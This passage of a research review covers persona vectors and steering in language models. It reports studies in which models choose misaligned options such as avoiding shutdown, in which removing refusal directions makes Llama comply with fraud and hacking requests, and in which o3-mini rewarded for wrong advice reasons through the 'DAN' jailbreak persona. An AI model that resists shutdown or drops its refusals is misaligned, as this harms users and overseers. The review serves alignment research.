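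The best evidence for binding comes from a test in which they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a given article of the constitution, trained on the rest, and asked questions that called for that article. The early model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the standard model never cited them. The early model can only have learned about those articles from the pretraining comments, yet the assistant used that knowledge as its own.

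Who is speaking also seems to matter. Smaller models trained with third-person comments on the documents, or plain summaries of them, had constitution scores close to the standard model's, so extra synthetic text alone doesn't explain the gain.

These results support the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. Minder and colleagues go further and say that post-training cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining. Their own data don't fit that claim, because switching to the constitution-based answers improved constitution scores in every version, including the standard one. The pretraining character is also very unlike anything in an ordinary corpus, since one consistent speaker appears 51 million times behind the assistant's own marker. The experiment shows that pretraining can shape an assistant's values, but not how much it normally does.

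Nearly all of the evidence is behavioural. Minder and colleagues did not extract a direction for the new character or check whether it moved the Assistant Axis. They intervened on only one internal direction, the refusal direction, which they removed from the finished models' weights. Refusals mostly disappeared in every version, but the early model kept its lead on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, so that lead doesn't depend on the refusal direction alone. Under an earlier post about the project, they wrote that measuring the effect on the models' internals was one of their main priorities. They have released the models and pretraining checkpoints, so others could measure it too.

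### Changing what the corpus says about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the stories about AI in the pretraining data, without including the assistant's voice. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For a second, a blocklist removed text about AI and about menacing nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, and repeats of other documents replaced it. The other two were trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

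The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each. The misaligned option always offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents about situations resembling 2,671 of the scenarios and held out the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option when told it was an AI assistant.

| Pretraining data | Questions with related documents | Held-back questions |
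|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to the held-back questions. The evidence that bad portrayals make a model worse is weaker. Adding them raised misalignment by six points on the related questions and not at all on the others. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as bad portrayals, so the model may simply have learned less about what an AI could gain by misbehaving.

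Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on unfiltered data. The gap was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after, so about two-thirds of it remained, but this comparison is rough because the prompt also changed.

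After post-training, the model pretrained on text about misaligned AI behaved better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early makes it easier to target in post-training. The result fits poorly with the simple view that the assistant inherits whatever character the corpus gives to AI.

The two experiments also had different results on timing. Minder and colleagues' comments changed values only when they were present from the start, while Tice and colleagues' documents had more effect on the base models when they came late. After post-training, 15.2% of choices were misaligned when the good examples were added only in the last 1% of training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents describe AIs facing much the same choices as the test, so a model could learn late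 in training that AIs in such stories take the safe option. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were less similar to the training text, and may have required something more like a general disposition.

Tice and colleagues report in an appendix that pretraining on good examples did not protect their models against emergent misalignment, which bears on how deep the change goes. They trained one model per condition and tested only the models' stated choices, leaving activations to later work. A natural next experiment would be to extract an assistant direction from each of the four released models, since they differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on.

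### Earlier assistants in the training data

Both experiments changed the resulting assistant by adding well under 2% to the training tokens. Chatbot text has entered pretraining corpora since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and these results make it more plausible that such text is one source of an assistant direction in a recent base model.

The open web now contains a large amount of such text. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) traces sites dominated by machine-generated text in Common Crawl, the web archive used to build many training corpora. These sites made up 2.0% of its sample in late 2022 and 25.0% by early 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 22.9% to 24.4% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in 35% of the pages in a July 2026 crawl that were dated after ChatGPT's release.

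These figures can't be read as shares of a training corpus, because developers filter the web heavily and mix in pages from earlier years. They also count any machine-written text, including product descriptions in which no assistant speaks. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined filtered corpora directly in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. In FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, a detector's estimate of AI-written text and the frequency of four telltale phrases, including "as a large language model", were both flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. These results show the trend but not the percentage of assistant dialogue, which would be the most relevant figure here. For text about AI, the closest figure is the 9.30% of pretraining data flagged by Tice and colleagues' blocklist, which includes text about fictional robots.

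Tice and colleagues' web corpus, DCLM, is less exposed to the problem. Thomas and colleagues note that its coverage stops before the chatbot era, so people wrote most of the text about AI used in the main stage of pretraining. The mid-training data came partly from other collections.

Some features of the assistant don't come from pretraining, even when the corpus contains chatbot text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) compared small Pythia models, whose corpus predates the spread of assistant transcripts, with OLMo 2, whose corpus includes them. The stock denial of being conscious was almost absent from both pretraining corpora but common in the fine-tuning data. Supervised fine-tuning made speaking as an AI the default, and preference training then suppressed claims to consciousness. Even so, the instruct model described a typical human day when asked for its own diary. The study examined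 only what models write, and only models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, but it suggests that a model can learn the assistant's standard account of itself much later than it learns to describe human life.

### Models trained only on old text

The cleanest way to exclude earlier assistants from the pretraining data is to use a model trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Both models can be downloaded from talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. Smaller alternatives include the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

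Nobody has reported extracting persona directions from talkie or any other model trained only on old text. The closest work is the *Neuron Persona Library*, which raises or lowers the activation of single neurons and then asks the model who it is. Qwen3-8B normally identifies itself as an AI, while talkie normally answers as a person of its time. The experiment uses only one question, with a language model labelling the replies, and doesn't test whether talkie separates helpful characters from theatrical ones as modern models do.

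A persona test should use talkie's base version. The chat version was first trained on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged its answers during preference training, and Claude Opus 4.6 played the other speaker in its practice conversations. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic, and an earlier version answered in listicles after reinforcement learning. The base version is also contaminated, since it can reproduce some details of the Second World War, but a few misdated documents are a much smaller concern than millions of chatbot answers.

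Moskvoretskii and colleagues' method would suit talkie, because a model trained on text up to 1930 can continue a story about a cruel man or a patient physician. Researchers could collect activations for a few hundred characters in talkie and its twin, then compare how the characters are arranged, as Lu and colleagues did across chat models. If clerks and physicians lay at one end of the main component in both models, and ghosts and bards at the other, human writing would be enough to produce that arrangement.

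A failure would be harder to interpret, because Talkie's text comes from scanned pages full of transcription errors, and old books differ from web text in many ways besides the absence of chatbots. A closer comparison would use web text from just before and just after 2022. Thomas and colleagues have already pretrained separate models on single years of web text, but at 411 million parameters these models may be too small to write a convincing character. Contrastive teacher forcing could still work with them, because it only requires a model to process text already written in character.

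## How much the extraction method decides what is found

A persona direction depends on both the model and the contrast researchers use to extract it. The main methods vary different things to create that contrast, and each can also capture something besides the persona.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What comes out | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive prompting | the instruction, and with it the model's answers | the questions | one direction per trait | wording that accompanies the trait |
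| Role averages with principal components | the role the model plays | the questions | a ranked list of directions | the choice of roles and their style |
| Sparse autoencoder features | ordinary text, without labels | the finished dictionary | many features to interpret | choosing features because they changed |
| Contrastive teacher forcing | the description of the author | every token of the answer | a small subspace | the wording of the description |
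| Misaligned against aligned answers | the judge's rating of the answer | the fine-tuned model and the questions | one direction | peculiarities of the fine-tuning data |
| Iterative nullspace projection | whether the prompt contains the persona instruction | the task | a subspace of 18 to 36 directions | the words of the instruction |

### Iterative nullspace projection

A difference of means gives one direction per contrast. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) argue that a single direction misses finer traits, which emerge only after the dominant direction is removed. They tested six "personas" in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: using emoji, writing in capitals, answering in Chinese, answering as an Indian assistant, refusing, and being frustrated.

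1. The model processes 350 maths problems, once with a persona instruction ("You are an assistant that uses emoji") and once with a neutral one.
2. At one layer, the researchers average the residual stream over all the tokens of each prompt.
3. They train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Its weights form a direction $w$.
4. They delete that direction from every average:

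$$\bar h \leftarrow \bar h - \frac{\bar h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w .$$

5. They train a new classifier on what is left and repeat until the classifier does no better than chance.

The deleted directions span the persona subspace. To strengthen or weaken the persona, Malik and ElSherief split each activation into the part inside the subspace, $h_p$, and the rest, $h_c$, then rescale the first part:

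$$\tilde h = h_c + \beta h_p .$$

At $\beta = 1$ nothing changes. Otherwise, the change is proportional to how strongly the prompt has already activated the persona, unlike in ordinary steering, which adds the same vector every time.

On 150 further maths problems, weakening the subspace significantly reduced the persona in five of six cases in Llama and in four of the five reported for Qwen. Weakening a difference-of-means vector did so in three cases in Llama and none in Qwen, but it reduced refusal in Llama by 21.6%, compared with 4.3% for the subspace. Strengthening a persona was less reliable, with the subspace method producing significant increases in three cases in Llama and one in Qwen. The comparison used layer 20 for every method, which may not suit them all equally.

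The number of directions is a poor measure of how complex a persona is. Suppose an instruction shifts a toy model's activations by $(2,1)$ on average, and the first coordinate has four times the variance of the second. A good classifier gives the noisier coordinate less weight, so its direction is proportional to $(1,2)$. Deleting that leaves the direction $(2,-1)$, along which the two averages still differ by

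$$\frac{2\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 1}{\sqrt 5} \approx 1.34 .$$

A second classifier can use this difference, so the method counts two directions even though the instruction shifted the activations along only one. Deleting $(2,1)$ itself would have made the averages equal in one step.

The emoji results also suggest that the first direction accounts for most of the effect. Answers contained an average of 9.5 emoji at the first step and 13.5 with the whole subspace. For refusal, the later directions had a clearer effect. Weakening a few directions was often enough to make Llama comply with requests involving fraud or hacking, while requests involving physical harm or harassment required weakening more of them. But the model may refuse those requests more firmly, in which case any intervention would overcome the refusals in the same order as it got stronger.

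The main confound is that the averages include the instruction's own tokens, so a classifier can succeed by detecting the word "emoji". Ten prompts worked almost as well as 350, as would be expected if the cue were that obvious. Malik and ElSherief also tried the last token alone and the instruction's tokens alone, but not the task's tokens alone, which would have excluded the instruction's words. The separation is only linear. After the deletions in Llama, linear classifiers scored 49% to 55%, but nonlinear ones still scored 63% to 79%.

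Their paper also shows how much principal components depend on the choice of roles. The first component of the averages for these six personas separated refusal from frustration. Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, and their first component separated consultants from bards.

### One trait in three formats

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how much the prompt format matters in a base model. The three formats were the description of Alex, dialogues that stop just before Alex's next line, and neutral scenarios for the model to continue as a story. In the last two, example dialogues or stories in the prompt established the character. They extracted an evil vector from the final OLMo-3 base model for each format, and another from all the texts pooled, then tested every vector on all three formats. The table shows the rise in the evil score.

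| Source of the vector | Description test | Dialogue test | Narration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 (n.s.) |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three pooled | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

Vectors from each format steer the model on the other formats' test sets, although the dialogue vector's effect on narration falls just short of significance ($p = 0.064$). But every pair of vectors from different formats has a cosine below 0.5. The choice of judge matters far less than the format. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction with a DeepSeek model as judge, each vector had a cosine of 0.93 to 0.99 with its original version.

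A shared component could explain both results. If the three vectors have one component in common and are otherwise at right angles, a cosine of 0.46 means the common component is about 0.68 of each vector's length, since $0.68^2 \approx 0.46$. That could be enough to steer all three formats. The rest of each vector would reflect the format, the kind of evil it brings out and sampling noise. The noise may be considerable for dialogue, where only 14% of the generated pairs passed the filter, compared with 72% for descriptions.

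The kind of evil varied with the extraction method. Steering with the description vector produced more characters who lash out when insulted, while steering with the dialogue vector produced more who say their cause justifies harm and very few who enjoy doing harm.

Changing only the prompt format at a single checkpoint brings the cosine between persona vectors below 0.5, so the cosine of about 0.3 between the earliest and final vectors may not reflect a major reorganisation during pretraining. Tracing the dialogue and narration vectors through pretraining would show whether the vectors from all three formats change in the same way.

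No format is clearly best. The description vector had the largest average effect, +12.8 compared with +12.2 for narration, but the text it produced was less coherent, scoring 56 compared with 72. In Apertus, the vector with the largest effect on each test set was the one from the same format.

### Nine vectors for risk-taking

Kocielnik and colleagues extracted nine vectors for the same risk disposition, including the one that failed to make models gamble more. They grouped the vectors by the source of the contrast and tested them all on the same two gambling games (turning over cards and inflating a balloon) and two questionnaires. The table gives each median effect as a multiple of the standard deviation of random directions' effects. They counted an effect as real if it was above 3.5.

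| Source of the contrast | Example | Effect on play | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | boards on which it turns over many or few cards | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | someone who "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | outgoing, imaginative and careless | 0.4 | 8.9 |

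Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors built from descriptions of a person changed what the models said about themselves but not how they played, while vectors built from the models' own choices did the opposite. The two kinds of vector are nearly at right angles. When the researchers removed the part of a vector that it shared with vectors of the other kind, it kept 92% to 102% of its effect.

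Combining a vector for play with the reverse of a vector for self-report moved the models' play and self-description in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A steered model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk.

Only the task-instruction vectors affected both outcomes, and much of their effect on play came from a shortcut. One instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, so its vector could raise the number the model chose. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them. The own-choice vectors then kept 74% of their effect on play, while the task-instruction vectors kept 32% and no longer exceeded the random controls at any steering strength.

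The own-choice vectors don't seem to capture a general willingness to take risks either, because they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. The boards on which a model turns over many cards presumably also offer better odds, so a vector built from them may represent those odds rather than the model's willingness to take risks.

None of the nine methods found a single direction for risk-taking that controls both self-description and action. This matters for persona vectors because researchers usually test them on a model's written answers to questions, and a vector that makes a model sound evil may not change its decisions in a task. The study covers only one disposition, single decisions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that self-description and action are also separate for other traits.

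### Traits that resist extraction

Zeng and colleagues applied contrastive prompting to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered general character, therapists' conduct, primary-school teachers' conduct and AI agents' approach to tasks. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering and at increasing steering strengths. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it; "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10; and "intractable" if it started below 70 and gained less than 10, or if the extraction failed.

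| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6 |

All nine traits of AI agents, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The six traits counted for gpt-oss-20b include "evil", although a vector that Zeng and colleagues extracted from a fine-tuned variant raised the original model's evil score to as much as 61.6.

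The other labels also depend on the procedure. The gain is an average over the layers tested, so a trait that gained 40 points at one of five layers and nothing at the other four would average 8 and count as intractable. Changing the required gain to 5 or 15 points relabelled up to ten traits per model.

"Natural" traits have a different problem, because their scores start near 100 and can't rise much. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait and steered in both directions. Subtracting the "dependable" vector lowered the trait's score from 93.5 to 68.9, so the vector did affect the trait, even though the score was 92.7 when they added it at the highest strength. Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically steer in the negative direction.

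In Feng and colleagues' experiment, "self-interested" was hard to induce. It rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, while "careless" rose from 2.8 to 96.2. They attribute the difficulty to safety training. Another possible explanation is that the model's self-interested examples were mild, which would have produced a weak vector regardless of what the model represents internally.

### Different vectors with the same effect

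Venkatesh and Kurapath show algebraically that a steering vector keeps the same effect if the later layers ignore whatever is added to it. To test this, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits and scored the resulting text with trait classifiers. Scores with and without the added vectors differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. They treat scores this close as equivalent.

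The models' outputs did change, though. In Qwen, the formality vector moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. The addition's effect carried through the later layers, even though it made little difference to the classifier's formality score.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding the perpendicular vector changed the output less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. The ratio of the first change to the second was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen, but it would be about $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ even if the output were equally sensitive to every direction. If all the vectors have length 1, adding a perpendicular one moves the activation by 1, while swapping the steering vector for a random one moves it by about $\sqrt 2$. The ratios in Llama, 0.47 to 0.68, are somewhat better evidence that the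 added directions matter less there.

They also estimated how many directions have no effect on the output by counting those along which activations hardly vary over 200 prompts. This method can't establish that number, because 200 prompts can show at most 200 directions of variation, and a direction along which activations don't normally vary may still affect the model's later layers.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that quite different vectors can raise the same trait score without producing identical outputs. The three evil vectors in OLMo-3 are a clearer example. Drake and Eberstadt's two directions are another, since both made the base model misaligned despite having little in common after whitening.

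This is why successful steering doesn't show which representation the model itself uses. In the toy model of the first section, pushing along either $x$ or $z$ produces hostile text, although the instruct model raises only $x$ when it plays a villain. To identify the coordinate the model uses, researchers would have to observe which one changes when it plays a villain without steering, then check whether removing that coordinate eliminates the hostility.

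The same ambiguity affects comparisons between a base model and its instruct version. If researchers use different prompts for the two models, a low cosine similarity between their persona directions may result from the prompts rather than from post-training.

A test by Kocielnik and colleagues can help show whether different-looking vectors work for the same reason. When they removed the directions of one other family of methods, their vectors from descriptions of risk-takers kept 72% of their effect on the questionnaires, on average. When they removed the directions of all the other families together, only 7% remained. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from a space the vectors shared with the others, although they had looked fairly independent when compared one pair at a time. The same test would show whether the three evil vectors' steering effect comes from the part they share.

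### Controls for a sound extraction

Steering with random vectors of the same length shows how much any vector of that size changes the behaviour. In Drake and Eberstadt's transplant, random directions produced well over a third as many misaligned answers as the persona direction did. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control. "Hallucinating" was one of their five most steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, but any large vector might disturb the model enough to make it invent things. Vectors made from shuffled labels are a stricter control.

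Style and topic need separate controls, because neither kind of control vector tests for them. Researchers can match the texts in advance. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each Big Five trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure, and then takes the activation at the last token.

Alternatively, researchers can extract style and topic separately and measure the overlap, as Nadaf did with the containment test in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf used twelve pairs of descriptions for each kind of contrast so that differences in variety wouldn't make one subspace look broader than another. Subtracting the overlap risks removing part of the trait, because a stylistic cue may belong to it. For example, turning over more cards is a shortcut in Kocielnik and colleagues' analysis, but it is also how a player takes more risk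 in that game.

Testing a vector on held-out questions checks whether it has captured the topics of the extraction questions. New questions in the same format aren't always enough, since the own-choice vectors failed in the second game. A stronger test also changes the format or the task.

Coherence checks are necessary because a judge may find a trait in text that is otherwise incoherent. General benchmarks are a poor substitute. Izawa and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how well the unsteered model predicts the text, did not reveal the damage in Qwen, just as MMLU had not. Scores on an instruction-following test fell only modestly, and coherence collapsed at steering strengths too weak for that test to detect.

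The measured misalignment rate also depends on how researchers count incoherent answers. If 10 of 100 answers are misaligned and another 50 are gibberish, the rate is 10% of all answers but 20% of the coherent ones. Drake and Eberstadt divide by all answers, so turning harmless answers into gibberish can't raise a vector's score.

A second extraction method helps most when its confounds differ from those of the first. Changing only the judge isn't enough, since both judges would select from answers to the same prompts. Contrastive prompting and contrastive teacher forcing make a better pair, but both can pick up the instruction, so it would also help to extract from a third set of texts, such as dialogue by human writers.

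Some evidence for an explanation in terms of character comes from a model's written reasoning, so it doesn't depend on activations or an autoencoder. After Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong advice, its reasoning included characters such as "AntiGPT" and "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak persona. Such characters appeared on substantially fewer prompts in models rewarded for correct advice. However, this evidence comes from a different model than the one in which Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature.
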